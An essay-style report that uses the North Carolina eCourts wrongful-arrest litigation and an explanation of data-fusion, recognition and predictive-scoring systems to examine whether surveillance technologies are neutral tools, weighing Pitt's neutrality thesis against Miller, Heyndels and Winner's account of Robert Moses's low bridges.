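# Are Surveillance and Analytics AI Systems Neutral Tools or Value-Laden Artifacts?

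## The question and the systems it is asked about

Surveillance and analytics systems are software, often connected to cameras or other sensors, that organisations such as police forces, border agencies, courts and companies use to gather, search and act on information about people. Some people hold that such a system is a neutral instrument, so only its users deserve praise or blame. Others hold that its design carries values and politics of its own. This disagreement is part of an older one in the philosophy of technology about artifacts, which are things, including software, that people make for a purpose. The disagreement matters in practice because people harmed by the use of these systems now sue the companies that sell them.

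One such lawsuit arose in North Carolina. The state's court administration bought the software, but police officers made arrests based on what it showed them. In February 2023 the administration began replacing an old system of paper and mainframes with eCourts, a set of linked databases that the Texas company Tyler Technologies designed under a ten-year contract worth $100 million. Within eCourts, Odyssey manages cases and eWarrants holds arrest warrants. That year officers arrested Kevin Spruill, who lives in Raleigh, three times. *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026) reported Spruill's account that all three arrests rested on one warrant, which officers had already served but eWarrants still listed. Each time, Spruill needed hours to persuade the officers that the system was wrong.

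Other people described similar experiences in a class action that began in May 2023. According to the regional news outlet The Assembly, the 13 plaintiffs said that defects in eCourts led to wrongful arrests or kept them in jail for days or weeks after they posted bond. Court officials logged more than 573 software defects in the weeks after the launch in the first four counties. In Mecklenburg County, the chief district judge warned of an "integration issue" between eWarrants and Odyssey eight days before the system went live there. Within four days of that launch, problems with the two programs had kept 66 people in jail too long.

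The defendants blamed human error for much of this. In April 2025 Tyler told the federal court that its system worked as designed and that, as merely a vendor, it could not answer for how others used the product (Sawicki, 2025, *Tyler Tech Says NC Digital Court System 'Works As Designed'*). It was not obvious who else would be held responsible, since the plaintiffs had dropped their claims against the court administration after a state Supreme Court ruling extended governmental immunity to court clerks. Judge William Osteen dismissed the claims against the Wake County sheriff because the plaintiffs had not established that deputies were liable for serving warrants that turned out to be invalid. He let the claims against Tyler and the Mecklenburg sheriff proceed, finding it plausible that defects in eCourts had caused the harm and that Tyler should have foreseen it.

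Tyler settled in September 2026 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to create a fund for people who were wrongfully arrested or detained. Hewlett (2026) noted in *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* that the deal needed a judge's approval. Because Tyler settled, no court ruled on whether the "merely a vendor" defence was valid.

Almost every dispute of this kind involves three parties: the developer, who builds and supplies the system (here, Tyler); the customer, who runs it (the court administration); and the watched person, whose data it handles (Spruill). The arresting officers were none of these, but acted on data that the customer shared with them. Their actions still count as downstream use, which means anything that a customer, or someone the customer shares with, does with the system after the developer supplies it.

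### How a data-fusion system works

eCourts is a records system, and nobody bought it in order to watch people. But it depends on the same operation as the systems that police and intelligence agencies do buy for that purpose. That operation is data fusion: joining records from separate sources so that staff can search and analyse them as one picture of a person, place or event. A prominent commercial example is Gotham, an investigative platform from the US company Palantir. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* (2025) describes how Gotham takes the data an agency already has, breaks it into small components and links them into one searchable web. Palantir's other main platform, Foundry, goes mostly to companies, and the company's public documentation for it explains the steps in some detail.

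The work starts with taking in records. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes "connectors" that copy data from source systems and "transforms" that clean it. The data needs cleaning because sources rarely use the same format. For example, 03/04/1990 means March 4 in one database and April 3 in another. The platform also tracks lineage, a record of where each dataset came from and what processing produced it. Sources can include databases, sensors and document stores, and for police they can also include driver files, police reports and subpoenaed social media data. The combined copy is only as current as its last update, so if a clerk marks a warrant as served in one database and the change never reaches the copy that officers consult, that copy stays wrong until somebody notices.

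The next step, entity resolution, decides which records refer to the same person or thing. This is hard because separate databases seldom share a reliable identifying number. A standard method, formalised by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969, compares two records field by field. For each field it uses two probabilities: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. A field that agrees contributes the ratio *m/u*, and a field that disagrees contributes (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Multiplying these ratios gives the strength of the evidence for a match.

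As an invented example, suppose a court record and a police record share a surname (*m* = 0.95, *u* = 0.01) and a date of birth (*m* = 0.97, *u* = 0.00005), but have different postcodes (*m* = 0.8, *u* = 0.02). The ratios are 95, 19,400 and about 0.2, and their product is roughly 376,000. If the police file covers a million people, any one of whom might be the person in the court record, the odds of a match before comparing the details are about one to a million. The evidence raises them to about 0.38 to 1, a probability of only 27%. Had the postcodes agreed, the probability would have been about 99%. In practice the operator sets two thresholds. The software joins pairs above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one apart, and sends the rest to a person for review. It can wrongly join two people's records, giving one of them the other's criminal record, or fail to join records that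 belong to the same person, who then appears as two people.

The joined records must then fit a data model, which determines what kinds of people, things and links the system can represent. Palantir calls its version the Ontology. According to the Foundry documentation, table rows become objects (such as a customer or an aircraft), columns become the properties of those objects, and relationships become links between them. In a police system, the object types might be person, vehicle, address and arrest, and the links might be "owns", "lives at" and "was arrested with". If the model has a link type for "associate of" but none for "cleared of", analysts can search for associates but not for people whom an investigation cleared. Palantir's *Ontology building* also describes actions, through which staff change the data or trigger decisions from inside the system, so an analyst's work can feed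 straight back into the records.

Once the model exists, staff can search it. DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025) reports that an officer using Gotham can see a person's name, age, address, fines and criminal record within seconds, and that data from selected phones and social media can be added to build a full profile. In *Palantir's Surveillance Service for Law Enforcement*, the security writer Bruce Schneier relays findings from a Gotham user manual obtained by the news site Motherboard. Police could use a name and its associated number plate to find where a car had been and when, and a name alone could lead to phone numbers, past addresses and bank accounts. Staff can also search for people by characteristic, and Techdirt's examples include a tattoo and an immigration status.

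Link analysis follows connections outward from one person. If everyone in the system has 20 links, going two steps out from a suspect can take in up to 400 people, most of whom have never met the suspect. Speed matters most here. Techdirt reports that cross-checking that once took investigators weeks now takes hours or less.

Many systems add alerts and scores. An alert is a standing search that notifies an officer when, say, a certain car passes a camera. A score is a number the software computes from a person's data to rank that person against others.

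The last component limits which users can open which records and logs who looked at what and when. Both functions depend on correct configuration. Palantir had been selling its police software on the strength of its privacy protections. The magazine Backchannel reported that an investigator named DeBrabander wrote to a Palantir engineer for help after finding that somebody in a gang crimes division had searched for a number plate mentioned in his case and could read the whole file.

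### Other kinds of system

People often use "surveillance AI" for different kinds of systems. Data fusion works on existing records, while recognition systems make new records of the physical world and fail in a different way.

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with those for a gallery of known faces, and returns the closest candidates with similarity scores. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, it returns candidates even when the right person is not in the gallery. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after such a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, alleging that the department's own policy treats matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the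 Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Osorio's suit is against the user of the system, whereas the North Carolina plaintiffs also pursued its maker.

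Number-plate recognition is technically simpler. A camera photographs a passing car, and software reads the characters and stores them with the time and place. A single reading reveals little, but months of readings can show a person's movements in detail. This can hurt someone even when every reading is accurate. In a suit reported in October 2026, Tyler Murkerson alleges that sheriff's deputies in Coweta County used plate cameras from the company Flock to retaliate against him for suing the sheriff. TechSpot's *Flock faces lawsuit after deputies allegedly used its cameras to retaliate* reports that he is suing Flock as well as the county, the sheriff and several individuals.

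Predictive scoring estimates what a person may do or what may happen to them. Type Investigations (2018) reported that Palantir had developed individualised prediction in New Orleans, and quoted a former law enforcement official who complained, "They're creating a target list". People confuse prediction with record-joining partly because the same platform can support both, but their outputs need different checks. If a joined record lists a warrant as outstanding, anyone can refute it by finding paperwork showing that officers have already served the warrant. A 30% risk score is much harder to refute for an individual, because it is compatible with that person committing a crime and with never committing one. The scores can only be checked by comparing them with outcomes for many people.

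General AI models, which can hold a conversation, write code and carry out tasks across many subjects, are the newest addition. Suppliers now connect them to joined data. Palantir's documentation, for example, lists an AI Platform (AIP) with which customers build AI agents and automations. In the simplest arrangement, an analyst types a question in ordinary language, and the model turns it into a database search and writes up the result. This lets people use the search tools without training, but the model may misread the question or misdescribe the answer even when every underlying record is correct.

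### Three questions in one dispute

An argument about whether a system like these is "just a tool" usually runs three questions together:

1. Can any artifact at all embody a moral or political value?
2. Do surveillance and analytics systems embody such values, and if so which ones?
3. Who answers for downstream use?

The neutrality thesis holds, roughly, that no artifact embodies values. If it is true, surveillance systems embody no values, since they are artifacts. But showing that it is false would not settle whether surveillance systems embody values, because somebody might believe that a border wall does and a searchable database does not.

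Responsibility for downstream use depends partly on other facts, such as what the developer knew, could have foreseen and promised in the contract. Tyler's "merely a vendor" defence was a claim about responsibility, which a company can make without any view on the philosophy of artifacts. Osteen likewise let the case go ahead on the ground of foreseeable defects, without asking whether software can hold values. Whether a tool's neutrality should affect its maker's responsibility is also in dispute.

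Part of the disagreement may come from what people mean by "technology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* distinguishes two core parts of the concept. One is instrumentality, the purposeful use of things to control our lives and surroundings. These things need not be made by anyone, so using a stone to crack a nut counts. The other is productivity, the making of new things that can do something in a controlled way. People who think first of use will tend to look for values in users, while those who think first of making will also want to know what the makers were doing.

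### What "value" and "neutral" mean here

In this report, a moral value is something that people have moral reason to protect or promote, such as privacy, liberty, safety or fair treatment. Price and mere usefulness are not moral values. An artifact is value-laden if it embodies a moral value, whether through the intention behind it, its function or what it makes likely. Calling an artifact value-laden is not necessarily a criticism, since a system with strict access rights might embody respect for privacy, if artifacts can embody values at all.

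Calling an artifact neutral means claiming that it has no moral or political value of its own, good or bad, and that only its uses do. The word is easy to misread because it sounds reassuring in ordinary speech.

Calling a system neutral does not imply that it is harmless or accurate. A person who thinks eCourts is a neutral tool can accept every detail of Spruill's story and blame the people who built, configured or relied on the system. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is inaccurate, but few would say that it has a moral outlook. Accuracy does not establish neutrality either, and some critics would object more to a face recognition system that never erred, since it could reliably identify everyone at a demonstration.

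A system is biased, as the term is used here, if its errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Bias in this sense does not settle whether a system is neutral. A defender of neutrality can attribute the bias to the people who chose the data, and a critic can find values even in a system whose errors fall evenly, for instance in the decision to build a searchable record of people's movements.

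Companies also use "neutral" in a commercial sense, to mean that they sell to any lawful buyer and don't take sides between buyers. A company can follow this policy whether its systems are neutral tools or value-laden artifacts.

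## The neutrality thesis and the argument for it

The neutrality thesis comes in several forms, and evidence against one may not count against another. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech and the thesis's most persistent defender, claimed that technological artifacts do not have, contain or have embedded in them any values. He added that they "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values", which extends the claim from existing artifacts to every artifact anyone could make. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, calls this the strong version: necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values.

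A single counterexample, even a hypothetical one, refutes the strong version of the thesis. This helps critics because historians dispute their most famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses allegedly designed to keep buses, and with them Black passengers, away from Long Island's beaches. If the bridges would have embodied racism had the story been true, the strong version is false even if the story is a legend. Critics can also refute the strong version while granting that some artifacts, such as hammers, are neutral.

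The weak version is that artifacts embody values, but these values always conflict and cancel out. To refute it, a critic would need to find an artifact whose values don't balance, which requires a way to weigh them. Heyndels doubts that such a "calculus of values" makes sense. A warrant database may serve public safety and endanger liberty, but without a common scale for the two, the claim that they cancel out has no clear meaning.

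A more modest claim is that most artifacts happen to be neutral. Counterexamples don't refute it, since it allows for exceptions. Refuting it would take something like a survey of artifacts. Paper clips and teaspoons may well be neutral. But the claim gives a company that sells face recognition little reason to call its product neutral, because the product could be one of the exceptions.

Neither side thinks that values exist in objects independently of people. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), the philosopher Boaz Miller, who rejects the thesis, accepts that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, because nobody is there to use it or be harmed by it. The dispute is about whether an artifact that people use and judge can itself embody a value, whatever a particular user does with it.

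### The case for neutrality

Most people who accept the thesis have never argued for it. They start from instrumentalism, the everyday view that technology is merely a means to ends its users choose. According to *On Guns and other Devices*, most people hold this view, and the US National Rifle Association relies on it when it argues that people, not guns, kill.

The best-known argument for neutrality is that the same object can serve opposite ends. Heyndels quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer "doesn't care" whether someone uses it to build a house or to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes the same point about GPS, which engineers developed for launching nuclear missiles and which now helps deliver pizzas. A carpenter and a torturer can use the same hammer, yet the moral difference between what they do is enormous. On this argument, the hammer can't explain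 that difference because it is the same in both cases.

The argument works well for hammers, but it depends on choosing objects with varied uses. It shows that use can make a large moral difference, not that the object never makes any. Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, raised this problem in a review of an earlier book in which Pitt called tools "inherently ideologically neutral". She objected that some technologies serve one specific purpose and nobody can use them in ways that thwart it. Her examples include biological weapons that kill soldiers and babies indiscriminately. A defender can reply that even a weapon with a single use does nothing until somebody releases it. That may be right, but the reply depends on a general claim that objects cannot have values, which needs its own argument now that the defender no longer relies on opposite uses.

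Defenders also point out that an artifact can mean different things to different people. Miller, a critic of the thesis, carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt like carrying "a heavy broomstick". The educator Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, compared it to becoming a superhero. If guns have a value of their own, it's hard to say which of the two perceived it.

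The last consideration is Pitt's moral worry that people who find values in machines will excuse themselves by blaming the machines. In his words, "You choose to use this machine to commit that act." Miller notes that this attacks the motives for rejecting the thesis and gives no reason to think the thesis true. The same worry applies to the neutrality thesis, since arms dealers use it to excuse themselves. A critic can also share Pitt's worry. Heyndels, for example, believes that artifacts can be value-laden but that human beings are still the proper targets of blame.

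### Pitt's argument

Pitt's fullest defence is a 2014 chapter whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, who reject the thesis, still treat Pitt's as the best defence of it. Miller reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. An artifact embodies a value in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify that value empirically from the artifact.
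2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or show that the "trivial sense" is not trivial.

Pitt does not defend the first premise directly, but Miller finds two sources of support for it in the chapter. One is pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes a practical difference. The other is Pitt's definition of a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. This definition supports the premise because a value that nobody could detect would hardly motivate anyone.

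Pitt defends the second premise with a challenge. He supposes we have the blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses in front of us and says, "Please point to the place where we see the value." A critic might point to the figure for the height of the bridge above the road. But the blueprint is full of figures, including the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks on what principle one of them is a human value when the rest are just measurements. He argues that inspecting the finished bridge doesn't help either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

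Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would embody. The football stadium at Virginia Tech means prestige to the university's president, a step towards a professional career to the players, and everything good about the university to students. And an artifact may fail to promote the value it supposedly embodies. If bus makers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower, cheaper buses, Black passengers could have reached the beach by public transport despite Moses.

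If these arguments fail, Pitt can fall back on an argument from the philosopher of science Richard Rudner. In 1953 Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Miller's example is a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings. Engineers deciding whether it is safe could wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it.

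Decision theory offers a simple way to state this point. Let *p* be the probability that the cheaper method is safe, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is unsafe, and *R* the loss from rejecting it if it is safe. Accepting has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If the engineers regard a collapse as 99 times as bad as paying for the more expensive method, they should demand 99% confidence, and if they regard it as 999 times as bad, they should demand 99.9%. Tests on concrete can improve the estimate of *p*, but they cannot determine the ratio of *A* to *R*. A developer faces the same kind of choice when setting the threshold above which software joins two people's records.

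Pitt accepts all this. Somebody weighed cost against safety in setting the ceiling, and in that sense the ceiling is value-laden. But he argues that every human decision involves such a weighing, so to call technology value-laden is only to say that people made decisions about it, which nobody denied.

### Must embodied values be identifiable?

Miller's basic objection to the first premise is that it confuses whether an artifact contains a value with whether anybody can detect it. Miller also thinks that Pitt's definition of a value builds in the conclusion. It defines values in terms of endorsement, which is something people do and bridges don't, so it rules out finding a value in a bridge from the start. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition leaves open whether objects can embody values. It also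 doesn't tie values to action, since someone can value the beauty of mathematics without being moved to do any.

Miller then offers two cases against the premise. A blind person may admire excellence in archery yet be unable to recognise a good archer, even though the archer embodies that excellence. Designers can also hide values. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and most passers-by never notice. According to Miller, such designs work so well partly because people seldom recognise the values in them.

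Heyndels accepts Miller's complaint about the definition but rejects the conclusion. If values are endorsements, nobody will find them in artifacts, but that makes the second premise question-begging and does not affect the first. Empirical evidence is not limited to sight. An experienced admirer might recognise a good archer from the way the archer talks, the steadiness of the draw or the time taken to shoot. A value can also be empirically identifiable even if a particular person cannot identify it. A programmer could learn from Twitter's code whether the company boosts its owner's posts, though someone who can't program could not. The benches show only that identification is sometimes difficult. To refute the first premise, Miller would need an artifact that embodies an empirically unidentifiable value, and the paper contains no such example.

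I doubt that there could be one.

Examples are unlikely to refute the first premise, because any evidence that the value was there would itself be a way of identifying it. But the premise is plausible only if "identify" covers anything that a competent investigator could establish by any empirical method, including archives and interviews. Pitt's blueprint challenge relies on a much narrower test, in which someone looks at a drawing and points to the value. On the narrow reading, the first premise is false, since many facts about artifacts, such as who commissioned them, are not visible in a drawing. On the broad reading, Pitt has to show that no empirical method can identify values in artifacts, and the blueprint challenge does not show this.

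### Can people identify values in artifacts?

Miller argues that artifacts can embody values. The designers of one computer game for teaching girls to program, for example, named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in their design documents. Some artifacts also express values openly, as a "danger" sign does, and the sign needs certain physical features to do this because people must be able to read it for it to protect them. Heyndels thinks a defender of neutrality can grant all of this, since the message needs paint and metal but those materials are still neutral with respect to it.

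Miller gives a better answer to the question of whose values the stadium embodies. A banknote is worth five dollars only because people believe it is, but its worth doesn't depend on any one person's opinion. Similarly, a cross in a church has a religious meaning even if some visitors interpret it differently. An object's physical form also limits the meanings people can plausibly give it. For example, people wouldn't see a university's prestige in a dozen dingy bleachers.

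Miller takes the imagined low buses to show that consequences are fallible evidence of what a designer valued. This makes the designer's values harder to identify, but not impossible, and consequences are not the only evidence. Winner began by asking why the overpasses were so low, and asking why a bench has bars leads to a purpose in the same way. If Pitt objects that this is reasoning rather than observation, Miller replies that science works this way too, since without theory J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron is only a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

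Heyndels believes these replies miss the assumption behind the blueprint challenge, which is that an artifact is only a physical object. If it were, Pitt would be right, because physics has no terms for values. But physics has no terms for functions either, and nobody can describe an artifact properly without saying what it is for. The philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers say technical artifacts have a dual nature because they are physical structures that people designed and also have functions, which refer to human purposes.

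Malfunction is the clearest evidence for this view. An inaccurate thermometer obeys the laws of physics just as an accurate one does, so it is wrong only in relation to what thermometers are for. Engineers and their employers routinely describe their products in these terms. When Tyler told the court that eCourts worked as designed, it made a claim about function that no physical description of the servers could confirm.

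Pitt's blueprint challenge proves too much because artifacts have a dual nature, both physical and functional. A reader who may mention only lengths and materials won't find the value on the drawing, but can't identify the structure as an overpass either, since "overpass" already describes what it does. Pitt's test would rule out functions along with values, and Pitt surely accepts that bridges are for crossing things.

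Functions can also be studied empirically. Biologists establish what hearts are for. Sociologists have argued that totem poles strengthen a tribe's identity even when no member intends or notices it. Historians use letters, plans and testimony to work out what builders wanted. Bernward Joerges, for example, attacked Winner's evidence about Moses's motives, which would make little sense if no evidence could bear on them.

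The weakest part of Heyndels's case is the step from functions to values. Heyndels proposes that people can morally approve or disapprove of intentions, and that when an artifact's original purpose is clear and most of its users share it, the artifact embodies the value, or the offence against a value, in that purpose. On this view, sea dikes embody safety, and gas chambers embody the evil for which the Nazis built them. But Pitt could agree that the bars on a bench function to keep people from lying down, and still locate the contempt for homeless people in the officials who ordered the bars. Heyndels admits that the values in artifacts derive from what people intend or culpably ignore. Whether a value that derives from people can also belong to the thing they made depends on what "embody" requires, and the dual nature of artifacts doesn't settle that.

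### Is embodiment trivial?

Heyndels leaves out the fallback about triviality when restating Pitt's argument, in order to concentrate on the strong version, but Miller addresses it. Miller argues that values in technology differ from values in other decisions because they last. When Moses built the parkways, segregation was widespread and eugenics passed for science. American attitudes have changed a great deal since, but the bridges are still as low as they were, because changing minds and repealing laws does not rebuild them.

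Replacing a durable thing can also be very hard, even when everyone wants to. Miller's examples include the New York subway, where making all stations accessible to disabled people would mean digging up much of the network and moving water, electricity and communications lines. Software can be hard to replace too. Miller cites a 2016 US government report that found 1970s computers with 8-inch floppy disks still running part of the country's nuclear forces. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a Commodore Amiga that a high school student programmed in the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning in 19 schools in 2015, and a replacement would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million. Old code also accumulates small fixes whose reasons nobody remembers, so rewriting it risks losing decisions the programmer didn't know about.

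Miller acknowledges that customs and constitutions last too, so the durability of artifacts may be only a difference of degree. One could also reply on Pitt's behalf that the bridge's height and its effect on buses last, but it doesn't follow that Moses's attitude does. Someone who discovered the bridges with no idea who built them would find the same obstacle. Durability therefore shows why it matters what people build into things, which answers the charge that the subject is unimportant. But a defender of neutrality can describe the same facts as lasting effects of dead people's values.

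The charge of triviality has a simpler weakness. It is trivial that everyone has a height, but a particular person's height is still information. Likewise, if every artifact reflects some weighing of risks, which weighing a given artifact reflects is still an open and sometimes important question. Two ceilings may reflect very different views of what a life is worth. Anyone who makes the charge has also given up the strong version of the neutrality thesis, since an artifact that trivially embodies values still embodies them.

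### Pitt's later arguments

Pitt kept the thesis but changed the argument for it. Robson and Tsou's student anthology *Technology Ethics* (2023) printed his chapter "Value-Free Technology?" next to an opposing one by the philosopher David Morrow. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compared the two chapters, drew on emails Pitt sent in 2024, and found two separate arguments in Pitt's chapter.

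One argument for neutrality starts from the claim that only particular things exist, such as this phone or that car, because only particular things are empirically identifiable. "Technology" is a name people give to collections of related things when they use them to get something done. Pitt calls such a collection a technological infrastructure. Since the collection does not exist in its own right, it cannot have values.

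This achieves little against Winner or Miller, who attribute values to particular bridges and benches, which exist by Pitt's own test. The notion of an infrastructure may even count against neutrality. In *What is the philosophy of technology?*, Pitt defines infrastructures as arrangements of "people, structures and materials" that make human activities possible. Heyndels observes that neutrality becomes much harder to defend once "technology" includes the people who build and run it, since people certainly have values. Pitt can insist that the values still belong only to those people, but in the same article he grants much of what the durability argument relies on. To drive to the shops, he needs carmakers, banks and road builders, and he must keep to the roads and obey their rules. The system restricts people as well as enabling them, and Pitt calls it "very hard to change".

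Pitt's other argument is meant to work even if artifacts exist independently in every relevant sense. Its premise is that people reveal their values in what they do, so someone who praises honesty but constantly lies does not value it. Objects don't act, so they reveal no values, and the only values we find in connection with a gun are those of the person who hunts or murders with it. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi judge Pitt's case stronger than Morrow's, partly for its logical coherence and partly because it keeps responsibility with individuals, societies and institutions. The point about responsibility makes the thesis more appealing, but it does less to show that the thesis is true.

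The dual-nature reply doesn't refute this argument, which doesn't assume that artifacts are mere lumps of matter. Its weakness is again its definition of values. If values are attitudes that show in conduct, then of course only agents have them. But as Heyndels points out, when people argue about autonomy or fairness, they mean the things someone might endorse, not the act of endorsing them. In that sense, it is reasonable to ask whether a dike serves safety or a database threatens privacy, although neither has attitudes.

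Pitt's case survives mostly as a demand for evidence, which critics of surveillance software ought to meet. Anyone who claims that a police database embodies suspicion of poor neighbourhoods should be able to say which features do so, and how they know those features have that purpose or effect. Sources of evidence include the design documents, the contract, the data model and the record of how officers use the system. A developer who answers that the software is only code repeats the mistake of the blueprint challenge, because code, like an overpass, is designed for a purpose.

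## Winner's argument that artifacts have politics

Pitt aimed the blueprint challenge at the American political theorist Langdon Winner. In his best-known essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986), first published in 1980, Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. Politics in this sense is not quite the same as a moral value, since a machine that strengthens managers against workers has politics whether or not anyone objects to it. But people have moral reasons to care who holds power over whom, so if Winner is right, his argument casts doubt on the neutrality thesis.

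Winner was arguing with sociologists as well as instrumentalists. Many social scientists thought the society around a technology explains everything important about it. Winner (2020) recalled in the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* that many of them dismissed the essay's question as a blunder. Winner agreed that social forces shape technology, but complained that researchers tend to stop examining a machine once they have found the powerful people behind it.

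The essay makes two claims, which need different evidence. The design claim is that people can settle a dispute in their community by building a device one way rather than another. The inherent-politics claim is that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular political order no matter how people build them.

### Settling a dispute by design

Winner took the story of the Long Island bridges from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses. About two hundred overpasses cross the island's parkways, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. On Caro's account, Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers mostly travelled by public transport, so they could not take them to Jones Beach, Moses's showpiece park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Drivers used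 the bridges like any others, so asking only whether people used them well or badly would miss all this.

Winner also discusses Cyrus McCormick II's reaper works in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for its foundry. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled moulders had. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then they had served their purpose of getting rid of the moulders who had organised a union.

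Winner's claim about design does not depend on bad intentions. For decades, architects and engineers designed buildings and buses that many disabled people could not use, mostly because nobody had thought about their needs. Nobody plotted the effects of the mechanical tomato harvester either, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

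These before-and-after figures can't separate the harvester's effects from those of other changes, such as the end in 1964 of the programme that had brought Mexican labourers to American farms. The price also excluded small growers only because each farm bought its own machine, and a cooperative could have shared one. Winner would not see this as an objection, since he applies his claim about design to flexible technologies, which people could have built or arranged differently. Some of the choices are about whether to adopt a technology at all. Others come later and look minor, such as adding electronic sorters to the harvester, which again shifted the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. Winner also counts who gets access to an organisation's computers among these later choices.

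Winner compares choices about technology to passing laws, because both set rules that people live under for generations. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and much less once they have spent money on it and formed habits around it.

### Is the story of the bridges true?

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traces the story to its sources and reports that Caro's evidence for Moses's motive rests on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who noticed the low bridges while driving and measured one at eleven feet. Koppelman could only infer the reason for the height. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive.

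The story combines three claims: that the bridges kept buses off the parkways, that Moses meant them to keep out poor and Black visitors, and that they did.

The bridges do stop buses. In 2016, Untapped Cities' *Robert Moses Lands Punch to Donald Trump Campaign from the Grave* reported that buses carrying journalists were too tall to follow Donald Trump's motorcade down the Northern State Parkway. But Joerges points out that the law kept buses off too. American parkways began as drives through parks for light carriages, and parkway authorities excluded commercial vehicles, including buses, almost everywhere. Joerges found one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. A notice from New York City (2017) still restricts the region's parkways to passenger cars no taller than 6 feet 11 inches.

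*Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022) quotes an interview in which Caro retells Shapiro's explanation of why Moses would build low bridges when the law already kept buses off the parkways. Shapiro said that Moses's side first got a law against buses, and then built the bridges low because a later legislature could change the law. This would explain having both barriers, but it doesn't show that prejudice lay behind them, since the same ban existed on parkways that Moses had nothing to do with.

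In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had doubted the story about Moses's motive, compared the clearances of 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, or just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro was probably right.

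That undermines Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. It does not rule out cost as the explanation, because lower bridges are also cheaper. History News Network's *Fact Check* quotes the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson, who rejects Caro's account and says that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design attributed their height to cost. Caro also reports that Black groups who chartered buses found it hard to get permits for the state parks. This would be better evidence of prejudice than the height of the bridges, but it comes from the same book. Prejudice is a plausible motive, but the case for it still depends heavily on what Shapiro remembered.

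The claim that the bridges succeeded is the weakest. A railway and a dense network of ordinary roads served Long Island, so the bridges made the trip to the beach longer for bus passengers but did not prevent it. Joerges adds that Jones Beach seems to have stayed mostly white even after many more Black families owned cars. Other obstacles mattered too, and in 1951 Moses wrote that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away.

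The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper made the point about access more bluntly in the same 1999 journal issue by printing a bus timetable. They had considered publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", according to a remark Berry (2015) quotes in a post to a historians' mailing list. The timetable shows that buses reach the beach by some road, but not what Moses wanted, which Woolgar and Cooper did not claim to have settled. In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) quotes their view that the story is a kind of urban legend, which people will keep retelling in new versions whatever historians find.

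### What depends on the story

An imaginary bridge is as good a counterexample to the strong version of the neutrality thesis as a real one. Proving the story true would not help Winner much against Pitt. Historical evidence cannot settle their disagreement, because Pitt can accept all of Caro's account and still attribute the prejudice to Moses rather than to the bridges.

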